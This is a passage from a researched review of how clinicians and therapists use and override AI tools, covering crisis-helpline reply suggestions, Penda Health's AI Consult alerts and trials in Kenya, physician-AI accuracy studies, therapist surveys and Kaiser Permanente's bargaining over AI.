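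The trial shows that suggestions can make untrained people's replies sound more empathic. The people who wrote the posts did not rate the replies, so the trial does not show whether they would have felt better understood. It also does not show whether suggestions would help psychotherapists, who train in this skill and may have less to gain.

### Suggested replies in real crisis conversations

A newer randomised trial, *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025), tested suggested replies for counsellors talking with people who were thinking about suicide. The counsellors worked at 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline. Before building the tool, Salmi asked staff whether they would prefer AI advice tailored to the conversation but of unknown origin, or a less specific suggestion from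 a similar past conversation. Most chose the past conversation, according to *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services*, an article from CWI, the Dutch research institute where Salmi worked.

The tool therefore searches 3,816 anonymised chats that help-seekers had rated positively. It finds the five moments most similar to the current one and shows what the counsellor wrote next, along with the three messages before it. Counsellors can see the context each suggested reply came from and judge whether that situation resembles the present one. The assistant for live chat did not allow this. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would put the suggestion into their own words.

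The trial compared 27 counsellors who had the tool with 21 who did not. The tool made no detectable difference to how well counsellors felt they had handled difficult situations. Those with the tool rated their handling at 7.5 out of 10, and those without it at 7.9. The researchers had wanted 74 participants, so they could have missed a small effect.

The records of use include 53 cases in which a counsellor asked for help at a suitable moment and, in the researchers' judgment, at least one of the five suggestions was usable. Counsellors adopted a suggestion in 15 of these cases, used parts of one in 21 and wrote something different in 17. They therefore rejected usable advice in nearly a third of the cases, presumably because they preferred their own reply.

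Counsellors also often consulted the tool at what the researchers considered the wrong time, frequently after they had already replied. Salmi and colleagues suggest that the counsellors lacked practice or did not yet trust the tool. Some may have been comparing their own reply with what a colleague once wrote, which would be a sensible way to learn from the tool.

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a "copilot" used by counsellors on a crisis hotline in India. When a counsellor asks for help in a WhatsApp conversation, the copilot drafts a complete reply, which the counsellor can send unchanged. The study was not a randomised trial, but it covers far more conversations than the others. In the first seven months, 108 counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using the copilot. Most of the counsellors who answered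 the researchers' survey had a postgraduate degree in psychology.

Counsellors substantially edited the draft in 27,778 cases, or 29.5%. Pham and colleagues describe the other 70.5% as messages without substantial edits. But they say they also excluded messages for which the counsellor had rejected the draft. The numbers add up only if the 70.5% includes these messages, so the share of drafts that counsellors rejected is unknown.

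When counsellors did edit a draft, they mostly shortened it and removed questions. In a language model's classification of the edits, 55% removed a question, a third removed an expression of empathy, and only 7.5% added one. HAILEY's developers aimed to add empathy to replies that lacked it, but these trained counsellors more often cut it from drafts that had too much or the wrong kind. In interviews and observed sessions, some explained that they wanted to build rapport before asking questions and to let the client lead.

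Almost all the counsellors surveyed found the copilot helpful, and 70% thought it had improved their skills, but more than half of those interviewed worried about losing skills. One feared being unready to move from text chats to telephone calls, where no draft would appear. Beginners gave the copilot slightly more credit for improving their skills, but only 45% of those with less than six months' experience agreed that it helped keep clients safe, compared with 86% of those with more than three years'. TheraTrack's participants might have expected beginners to be more trusting in both respects.

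The study did not measure whether clients benefited, and it cannot show how carefully counsellors read the drafts they barely changed. Some of those drafts were presumably good, but counsellors may have sent others because they were handling several conversations at once. Pham and colleagues suspect that asking counsellors to approve complete drafts favours speed over engagement with the client. They propose offering a single phrase or a safety warning instead, so that the counsellor still has to write the message. Nobody yet knows whether that would save as much time.

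## Primary care alerts that clinicians may ignore

AI Consult, a tool that clinicians in Kenya already use with patients, resembles Pham and colleagues' idea of a safety warning in place of a complete draft. The clinician examines the patient, writes the notes and chooses the treatment, and the software comments on what the clinician has entered. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, developed the tool with its electronic records supplier. In 2025 Penda studied it with OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model does the analysis.

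The users were clinical officers, not therapists. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care, and their training consists of three years of study and a supervised year in practice.

### How AI Consult reads a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda tested in 2025. The clinician fills in the patient's record during the visit. Each time the clinician moves out of one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines, details of what Penda's clinics can offer, and examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

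| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing; opening it is optional |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the entry or leave it as it is. If the clinician changes it, the software rechecks the record and may replace the red with yellow or green.

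NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports how a yellow alert helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, catch a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. She thought his fever and stuffy nose came from a cold. The alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong.

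### What clinicians' feedback changed

In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but warns that overconfident clinicians will not ask. Penda therefore made the next version run automatically.

That created the opposite risk of too many interruptions, which much of the later design work addressed. In early tests, the software showed a red alert whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed how Penda's clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also removed prompts for tests that the clinics did not have. Clinicians had been waiting in case an alert appeared, so Penda added the green tick to show that the check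 was finished.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda had considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

Clinicians had less power than Korom and colleagues' term "codesign" suggests, because Penda's quality and IT teams wrote the specifications and management decided to introduce the tool. But clinicians' objections did lead to changes in the timing and subjects of the software's alerts.

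### The employer counts the ignored alerts

Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians at the end of January 2025. For the others, the software ran in the background without showing them anything, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red rating unresolved, or "left in red", so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them.

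Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good, and began a campaign to get clinicians to respond. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told clinicians what share of their visits they had left in red and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

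Clinicians could still ignore an alert, but their employer now counted how often they did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't distinguish alerts that clinicians considered and rejected from alerts that nobody read. One clinician complained of getting red ratings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. That clinician could make the right decision every time and still rank badly. Korom and colleagues describe the rankings as encouragement and report no penalties, but a ranking gives clinicians a reason to agree with the software, or to word their notes to get a green rating.

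Penda also had good reason to worry about ignored alerts. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which the software issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because alerts were not yet displaying reliably.

### Fewer errors in the notes

The study covered 15 clinics and 106 clinicians, 57 with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues give the number of visits as 39,849, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The main results come from March and April 2025, after the campaign had begun. The error rates below are approximate, worked out from the published reductions:

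| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

During the first month, before the campaign, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were much smaller and could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned from it, as the share of their visits that triggered a red rating at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group changed little.

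The panel rated what clinicians wrote, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better record-keeping. The panel's physicians also often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.69 for the two therapists who scored stroke patients' movements.

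Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result. It supplied the model, funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. OpenAI presents the project as a way to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them.

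### The randomised trial

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately, from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

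The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

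The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One of them told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The tool did improve the notes again. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often with the tool than without it.

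These physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which provides rare evidence on whether clinicians ignored the right ones. They rated 918 of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and did not follow 232. Even if those 232 included all 82 neutral or bad alerts, at least 150 of them gave advice that the panel considered sound. That is underreliance, although some of the sound advice may not have been necessary.

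The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions about alerts (72%) to be unjustified. Clinicians refused the advice in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed it at least in part. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how much of the advice clinicians took, and the 72% is not the share of refusals that were unjustified.

Clinicians can also accept harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by the same group, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to ask for advice. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. In 115 visits the software recommended something actively harmful, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Penda's earlier audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice.

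### When overriding the AI makes care worse

The main objection to a clinician's veto is underreliance, in which clinicians reject correct advice. A veto improves care only if clinicians use it mostly on wrong advice. If the software is right more often than the clinician, and the clinician cannot tell when the software is wrong, most refusals will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Some people conclude that AI should make certain decisions alone. The medical information service epocrates describes an article suggesting that AI alone may soon outperform both physicians and "physician-controlled hybrids" at five basic cognitive tasks. Two of the article's four authors have a commercial interest in autonomous care.

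An experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, makes it possible to count what refusals cost. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 written questions each, saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The veto mattered in the cases where one party was right and the other wrong:

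| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |

When physicians rejected CORA's answer, they kept 31 right answers of their own and missed 61 right answers from CORA. If they had always adopted its answer, they would have been right in 87.5% of cases, about five percentage points more than they achieved.

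The sources did not help physicians much in deciding when to reject CORA's answers. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no support. These numbers are small, but they suggest a risk for any design that shows the basis for its output by default, including the source links in TheraTrack, because a passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer look proven.

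Other comparisons had similar results. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources. They scored higher with both ways of working with AI, but not as high as the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026), which tested a system for rare diseases, also found that physicians did better with the system's help, but not as well as the system alone. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was the better one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial errors after seeing the AI's advice.

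*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a less one-sided result. Its expanded 2026 version added a randomised study of 101 American physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. They had no AI for two cases, a chat assistant running GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case by how much they would help or harm the patient.

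Physicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than leading models alone. According to the chat records, they often left out good recommendations from the assistant. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the assistant's responses in their chats.

This supports the objection to the veto, because selecting from the AI's advice produced worse plans than taking all of it. But it also supports involving physicians, because the combined plan beat the assistant's by including things that only the physicians had thought of. The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by omitting something important. Clinicians who write a plan first,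 as AI Consult's users do, might repair such an omission, but those who can only approve or reject an output will not.

### Written cases and real patients

Nearly all of these comparisons used written cases, in which someone has already decided what information matters. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system AMIE did better than primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversations. *Beyond autonomy* points out that AMIE worked only in text, with unlimited time, no real patients and no clinical responsibility.

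The scoring can also favour the AI. Wu and colleagues' specialists rated harm to the patient and ignored cost, so an extra test or referral of little value barely lowered a plan's score. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites research that found that language models recommended more tests and referrals than treating physicians did, and that clinicians' plans for real outpatients were more practical and cost-effective than the AI's. Its own experiment had only nine primary care physicians, who raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% with AI. They filtered the AI's suggestions and made very few harmful changes.

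AI Consult's users had similar reasons for refusing advice. They asked Penda to include locally available drugs and treatments suited to clinics with few resources. A clinician loses nothing by ignoring a recommendation for a drug the patient cannot get, even if a panel would mark the recommendation as correct.

This reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. The Kenyan panel knew local practice, reviewed alerts from real visits and still found most of them sound. No one has shown that clinicians' refusals improve patients' health in ordinary care. To get better evidence, someone would have to examine the same patients independently of the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) partly did this by using on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate AI support at two Nigerian clinics.

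### Decisions without a single right answer

The objection also assumes a right answer for the clinician to override, which psychotherapy often lacks. Two therapists may respond differently to the same disclosure without either being wrong, and the client's wishes affect which response is better. If therapists cannot agree on what a good summary contains, as in the test of the live-chat assistant, it means little to claim that software writes more accurate summaries than they do.

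This supports a veto over some decisions more than others. Later events can show whether a warning that a client's symptoms are getting worse, or that the client will attempt suicide, was correct. Therapists are often poor judges of their clients' progress, so a therapist who routinely dismisses accurate warnings could harm clients, just as a clinical officer could by ignoring a correct red alert. The case for a veto is stronger when the software recommends how to respond to a warning, because the right response depends more on the client's circumstances and wishes.

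### Who answers for the decision

Even if software were more accurate, someone would have to answer to the patient when it was wrong. epocrates notes that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human, and some laws allow only licensed people to make therapeutic decisions. It would be unfair to hold clinicians responsible for decisions they could not change.

That argument is about fairness, and it does not make clinicians' refusals more accurate. A hospital could also itself accept responsibility for automated decisions, as it does for other equipment. But as long as clinicians are responsible, they need to be able to refuse, and their employers need to know how those refusals turn out. Penda's software stores each alert with the final notes, so independent clinicians can check a sample of refusals, as they did in the trial. If most refusals of one type of alert were mistakes,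 a clinic could require a second clinician's opinion before anyone ignored that type. If most were justified, Penda would have reason to change the alert and stop counting it against staff who ignore it.

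## Generative AI tools that therapists did not help design

Penda's clinicians could complain about AI Consult to the people who maintained it, and some of their complaints led to changes in the alerts. Therapists who use ChatGPT or a commercial note-writing tool rarely have that influence. They get a finished tool and have to decide whether and how to use it.

### How many therapists use AI

The share of US psychologists who said they used AI in their work rose from 29% in 2024 to 56% a year later, according to American Psychological Association surveys reported in WBHM's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds*.

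*Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share internationally. Of 766 professionals surveyed in 30 countries between January and March 2026, 54.6% had deliberately used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice. Just over half of those surveyed were in Germany. Of the professionals who had used generative AI, 85% had used ChatGPT. The most common purpose was treatment planning (42% of users), followed by administration (41%) and educational material for clients (40%). About 31% had used it for session notes.

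These figures don't distinguish therapists who tried ChatGPT once from those who use it every day. In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) found that about 30% of respondents used generative AI for work daily or weekly, and more than a third never had. Curiosity was the best predictor of whether someone intended to use it professionally, followed by the belief that it would improve their work. Both surveys relied on volunteers, who may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

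### Interviews with 18 American therapists

For *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (2026), Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 licensed psychotherapists in the United States by video for about an hour each between January and May 2025. Fourteen had ten years' experience or less. Those who had never used generative AI first received a web page on its clinical uses and ethics, then discussed how far they would trust the technology.

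Six participants had used AI to create homework, for example by turning ideas from a book into a worksheet in everyday language. Four had used it for session notes. One of them described recording the session with the client's consent, having the software draft a note from the transcript, and editing the note before adding it to the client's record. Others used AI to brainstorm, to word the goals of a treatment plan, or to translate a breathing exercise into Spanish.

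The therapists' trust depended more on their own ability to direct the software than on its quality. Kuang and colleagues call this the "hand on the wheel" rule. The therapists wanted to decide what went in, edit what came out and delete what they did not want kept. "I trust myself to be a good prompter," one said. She used ChatGPT for other tasks but relied on people for case conceptualisation, the therapist's account of what is troubling a client and why.

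Not everyone drew the line there. One of the paper's examples of brainstorming is a request for an AI tool to write three paragraphs of case conceptualisation about a client with anxiety. Kuang and colleagues describe documentation as low-stakes in one passage and high-stakes in another. Therapists may also be less cautious in using AI than they say. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) analyses comments from 354 of the professionals in the researchers' international survey. The commenters readily endorsed AI for paperwork but rarely mentioned treatment planning, the most common use in the same survey. The researchers suggest that this use may feel less acceptable to admit.

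### Why checking the output was not enough

Kuang and colleagues conclude that their participants needed to be able to review outputs but also wanted to keep authority over interpretation, remain ethically responsible and keep their relationship with the client central.

Suppose a therapist asks ChatGPT why a client keeps cancelling sessions, and it suggests that the client fears intimacy. The therapist can delete the answer but may still interpret the client's next remark as a sign of that fear. Kuang and colleagues warn that therapists can feel in control while the model reinforces their existing assumptions, and that an answer that matches those assumptions may feel like confirmation. A veto offers little protection against this, because therapists have no obvious reason to reject an answer they agree with.

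Ethical responsibility also covers things the output does not show, such as how a tool handles client data. One participant would not let software record her sessions because she did not understand how it collected and stored the information. Even if the resulting note were accurate, the recording could still expose the client.

The participants' worries about the therapeutic relationship were mainly about clients talking to chatbots. One said that therapy often involves learning to tolerate not feeling good, and feared that a chatbot would tell clients what they wanted to hear. Checking each message for errors would not prevent this harm, which would come from months of agreeable replies.

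The interviews show what these therapists value, but not whether clients do better when therapists, rather than AI, do the interpreting. Commenters in the international survey similarly accepted AI for peripheral tasks but not for the core of therapy. Blease and colleagues suggest that this boundary may be based partly on evidence and partly on self-interest. They add that the commenters largely ignored people who cannot get therapy, for whom the alternative to a chatbot may be no support.

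### What a therapist can still refuse

A therapist can discard any output of a finished tool or decline to use the tool. Several commenters in Blease and colleagues' survey had limited or stopped their use of note-writing tools because of concerns about data protection. Therapists in their own practice can refuse in these ways immediately, without anyone's agreement.

A therapist can tell ChatGPT to leave diagnostic terms out of a worksheet, but this doesn't change what the product does for others. The therapist also has no say over the data used to train the model. By contrast, the stroke software let therapists change the rules behind a patient's score, and the therapists who worked on TheraTrack helped decide what it should do.

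Even users' control over their own data may depend on the company. One participant in Kuang and colleagues' study trusted Blueprint, a note-writing tool, because he could delete his session transcripts, and he said he would distrust it if the company removed that function. If that happened, he could stop using Blueprint but could not make the company restore the function.

Discarding a note does not undo the recording it was made from, so a therapist who objects to recording has to refuse before the session starts.

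Therapists also cannot refuse generative AI on their clients' behalf. In the survey by Vernmark and Andersson, 44.6% of respondents had patients or clients who used it for their mental health. One of the American therapists suggested asking new clients about AI the way therapists ask about social media, which at least brings the subject into therapy.

### Pressure from companies, insurers and employers

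Several of the 18 therapists distrusted the businesses behind the tools more than the technology. One thought start-ups were calling their chatbots assistants while preparing to replace therapists. Another expected insurers to promote AI as a "cheaper, better, quicker fix". If that happened, a therapist could decline every AI tool and still lose clients to a chatbot covered by insurance.

So far this is mostly a fear. Kuang and colleagues cite two signs of the trend. Private insurers have partnered with digital mental health platforms, and Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has paid providers since January 2025 for prescribing certain approved digital treatments. These examples show that insurers will pay for software, but not that they are making clients use it instead of seeing a therapist. Under the Medicare rule, a clinician still has to prescribe the treatment.

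Employers have a more direct influence. *Navigating the complexity of AI adoption in psychotherapy* (Cecil, Schaffernak and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups held in Germany in 2024 with 13 patients and 19 therapists, 17 of whom were still in training. One therapist said that people with their own practice could introduce AI more easily, while staff in a clinic depended on "the decisions of the person in charge". Another expected clinic managers to be interested in AI because they think about the market. The therapists were discussing adopting a tool, but clinic staff depend on the person in charge in the same way when they want to refuse one.

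Many workplaces seem to have no clear position. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 18.1% of respondents said that their employer or professional organisation had encouraged them to use generative AI in the past year, and 8.2% said it had prohibited AI. At least 564 of the 766 reported neither, and 81% had received no training.

A lack of rules leaves self-employed therapists free to experiment, but it can make refusal harder for employees, who have no rule to cite when a manager asks why their notes take longer than a colleague's. A written rule that staff may decline recording without penalty would help them more than a general assurance that AI is optional. At Kaiser Permanente, disputes over session recording and triage have gone to collective bargaining.

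### A chatbot between client and therapist

Giving therapists more control would not help clients whose difficulty is with the therapist. In *Relational Mediators*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 therapists and 12 clients from marginalised groups in China, including LGBTQ+ people. They found that institutional barriers made it hard to build trust. Clients also had to educate therapists about their identities, and struggled to stay open about themselves in therapy and in daily life.

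Quan and colleagues propose using chatbots as "boundary objects", a sociological term for things that help groups with different knowledge work together, even though each group uses them in its own way. Such a chatbot would fill gaps in what the client and therapist know about each other's worlds, reduce the power imbalance between them and connect the sessions with the rest of the client's life. It might help a client find words for a feeling, or clear up a misunderstanding.

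Some American therapists had seen ChatGPT play a similar role. One client used it to organise their thoughts before an appointment, which gave the session a starting point. Another had quarrelled with his roommate, and ChatGPT suggested an apology. His therapist thought that a client might get angry at her for suggesting this, but would have nobody to be angry with if a computer suggested it.

The two studies differ about the therapist's power. Kuang and colleagues' participants mostly accepted clients' use of AI, provided the therapist could oversee it. Quan and colleagues regard the therapist's greater power as part of the problem, and one of their design guidelines is that the visibility of data should be negotiable. These positions conflict because a client who asks a chatbot how to tell a therapist "you have misunderstood me" may not want the therapist to read the conversation.

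The proposal is based on interviews, so it is not evidence that such a chatbot would improve therapy. The chatbot could also add confusion. A therapist in the German focus groups compared having AI in the therapeutic relationship to having two therapists work with the same patient.

### Advice to reason before consulting AI

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) advises therapists facing these choices. A work group of ten people published it that September. The Society is a division of the American Psychological Association, but the advice is not the association's policy.

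The work group wants psychologists to judge a tool before it becomes part of their routine, because "a tool is far easier to decline than to remove". It wants them to ask whether the tool strengthens or weakens the relationships their work depends on, whether it keeps the psychologist accountable, and whether it respects the patient's story and culture. Once they use a tool, the group wants them to protect confidentiality, check its output and review AI-assisted notes before filing them.

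Above all, the work group recommends that psychologists reason independently before consulting AI whenever feasible. A psychologist who reads the AI's answer first anchors on it and revises it instead of forming a separate analysis. Reasoning first also gives the psychologist something to compare with the output. This matters most for omissions, which a reader can notice only by knowing what should be there. For example, the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites research suggesting that note-writing tools may overemphasise symptoms and record too little about the treatment. A therapist who rereads such notes could gradually come to see the client mainly in terms of symptoms.

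The work group says that a psychologist who asks the model first "has delegated the judgment, whatever the note says afterward", but the experimental evidence does not support so firm a rule. The group draws on the trial in Pakistan with planted errors, which did not test whether reasoning first would have helped. Answering first did not improve doctors' performance in Everett and colleagues' trial, and wrong output still misled some of the therapists in Lee and Chew's experiment.

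Both experiments used tasks with an agreed answer. A case conceptualisation may have several plausible accounts, so a therapist has more reason to worry about adopting the first one. The advice is therefore reasonable for psychotherapy, but it is based on an argument about anchoring, not on a test with therapists.

### Do clinicians lose skills when they use AI?

Reasoning first might also protect therapists from deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy says this happens "one outsourced formulation or note at a time", and suggests that training programmes consider delaying note-writing tools until trainees can write competent notes themselves. The Blueprint user in the American interviews, who also teaches, had the same concern about students.

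The trial in Pakistan measured overreliance, which is different from deskilling. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test clinicians without AI once they are used to working with it.

Budzyń and colleagues did something close to this in 2025 with doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so deskilling may not be limited to beginners. However, the study compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

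The Polish result is a reason to study therapists, but it doesn't predict what will happen to them, because spotting a growth on a screen has little in common with understanding a client. Clinicians can also learn from using AI, as they seem to have done at Penda.

For therapists, the evidence on how AI affects their skills is mainly opinion. Some commenters in the survey by Blease and colleagues feared that routine use would erode clinical reasoning and reflective practice. Counsellors on the Indian crisis hotline were divided about how the copilot affected their skills. Neither study tested what the therapists or counsellors could do without AI.

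A better study would ask therapists to conceptualise cases without AI, before and after several months of using it. It would compare these therapists with colleagues who had not used AI. If some of the AI users always wrote their own account first, the study could also test the work group's main recommendation. Trainees would need a separate comparison, because the concern about them is that they may never learn the skill.

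## Kaiser Permanente and the bargaining over AI in mental health care

Therapists who cannot individually refuse their employer's software can try to refuse it together through a union contract. Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit American organisation that sells health insurance and runs its own hospitals and clinics. It has 12.9 million members and more than 240,000 employees, according to *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026). It has negotiated over AI with three groups of staff, with different results.

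The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) represents about 2,400 psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians at Kaiser in Northern California, and a similar number in Southern California under a separate contract. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians, other professionals and service staff. The Alliance's agreement is therefore evidence about health workers in general, while the NUHW negotiations directly concern psychotherapists.

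### Southern California's clause on replacing staff

NUHW's members in Southern California went on strike in October 2024 for the pay and benefits that their colleagues in Northern California had, according to ABC7's *Kaiser, National Union of Healthcare Workers reach tentative deal, ending monthslong strike*. Two outside mediators helped the sides reach a deal. The resulting 2025 contract has a clause, quoted in an NUHW fact sheet, that the use of new technologies, including AI, "is not to replace but to assist bargaining unit employees", meaning the staff the contract covers.

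The clause protects jobs more than clinical decisions. If Kaiser dismissed therapists and gave their clients a chatbot, the union could argue that Kaiser had broken the contract. But a therapist could hardly use the clause to remove an input from a model or keep recording software out of sessions, because Kaiser could answer that the software assists the therapist. In KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, the union says the contract limits AI to documentation and other background tasks. The words quoted in the fact sheet contain no such limit, and even that limit would allow software that records sessions to write notes, since this is documentation.

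It may also be hard to prove that software has replaced anyone. Suppose ten therapists spend part of their week on triage, the first assessment of what care a patient needs and how urgently. Kaiser introduces an online questionnaire that halves the number of triage calls, and over the next two years it doesn't fill the posts of three therapists who retire. No therapist has lost a job, but the software now does work that therapists used to do. Whether this breaks the contract depends on whether "replace" refers to employees or to their work.

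The union's descriptions leave some doubt about how firm the promise is. NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026) describes the clause as being about the "intention" of new technologies. A statement of intention is harder to enforce than a ban, since Kaiser could say that it meant to assist therapists and later found it needed fewer of them.

The clause's one clear strength is that it covers new technologies of any kind, so Kaiser could not avoid it by showing that a program follows fixed rules and is therefore not AI.

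ABC7 does not mention AI among the strikers' demands, so it is unclear how hard the union had to fight for the clause. Kaiser has since refused to give Northern California's therapists the same wording. According to NUHW, when clinicians asked whether AI might replace their jobs, Kaiser said it needed "flexibility".

### How Kaiser and the Alliance negotiated

Kaiser and its unions set up a formal partnership in 1997 after several strikes, and they have often used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before either makes proposals. The facilitators used the example of two people who both want an orange, and asked the negotiators to find out what each person needed it for.

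For the 2025 contract, Kaiser and the Alliance assigned the topic of AI to a special subgroup of 17 union and 17 management representatives. The subgroup met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days at a time. Kochan and colleagues observed these sessions and some of the unions' private meetings, but none of management's.

Union representatives repeatedly asked for a full list of the AI tools Kaiser already used. Managers said compiling one might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to Kaiser's decentralised purchasing, in which regions and departments buy their own technology, and partly to the small number of IT staff in the subgroup. The missing list is a basic obstacle to refusal, because employees cannot object to a tool they don't know about.

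The two sides also disagreed over the word "override". Managers pointed out that the law requires licensed clinicians to make certain decisions and holds them accountable, implying that clinicians' authority to overrule software was already protected. Union representatives asked what would happen to unlicensed staff, whose experience might also give them good reason to disagree with a recommendation.

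The managers' argument is incomplete even for licensed clinicians, because a licence does not prevent an employer from tracking and comparing how often they overrule the AI. At Penda Health, clinical officers could always ignore a red alert, but their employer counted how often they did and ranked them against their colleagues.

### When does "inception" begin?

The main dispute was about when employees should become involved. Union representatives wanted to take part from "inception", which for them meant deciding what problem needed solving and whether technology was a good way to solve it. They described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking staff, and times when it had invited comments and then not used them. Some managers thought staff could realistically join only when Kaiser began planning how to introduce a tool.

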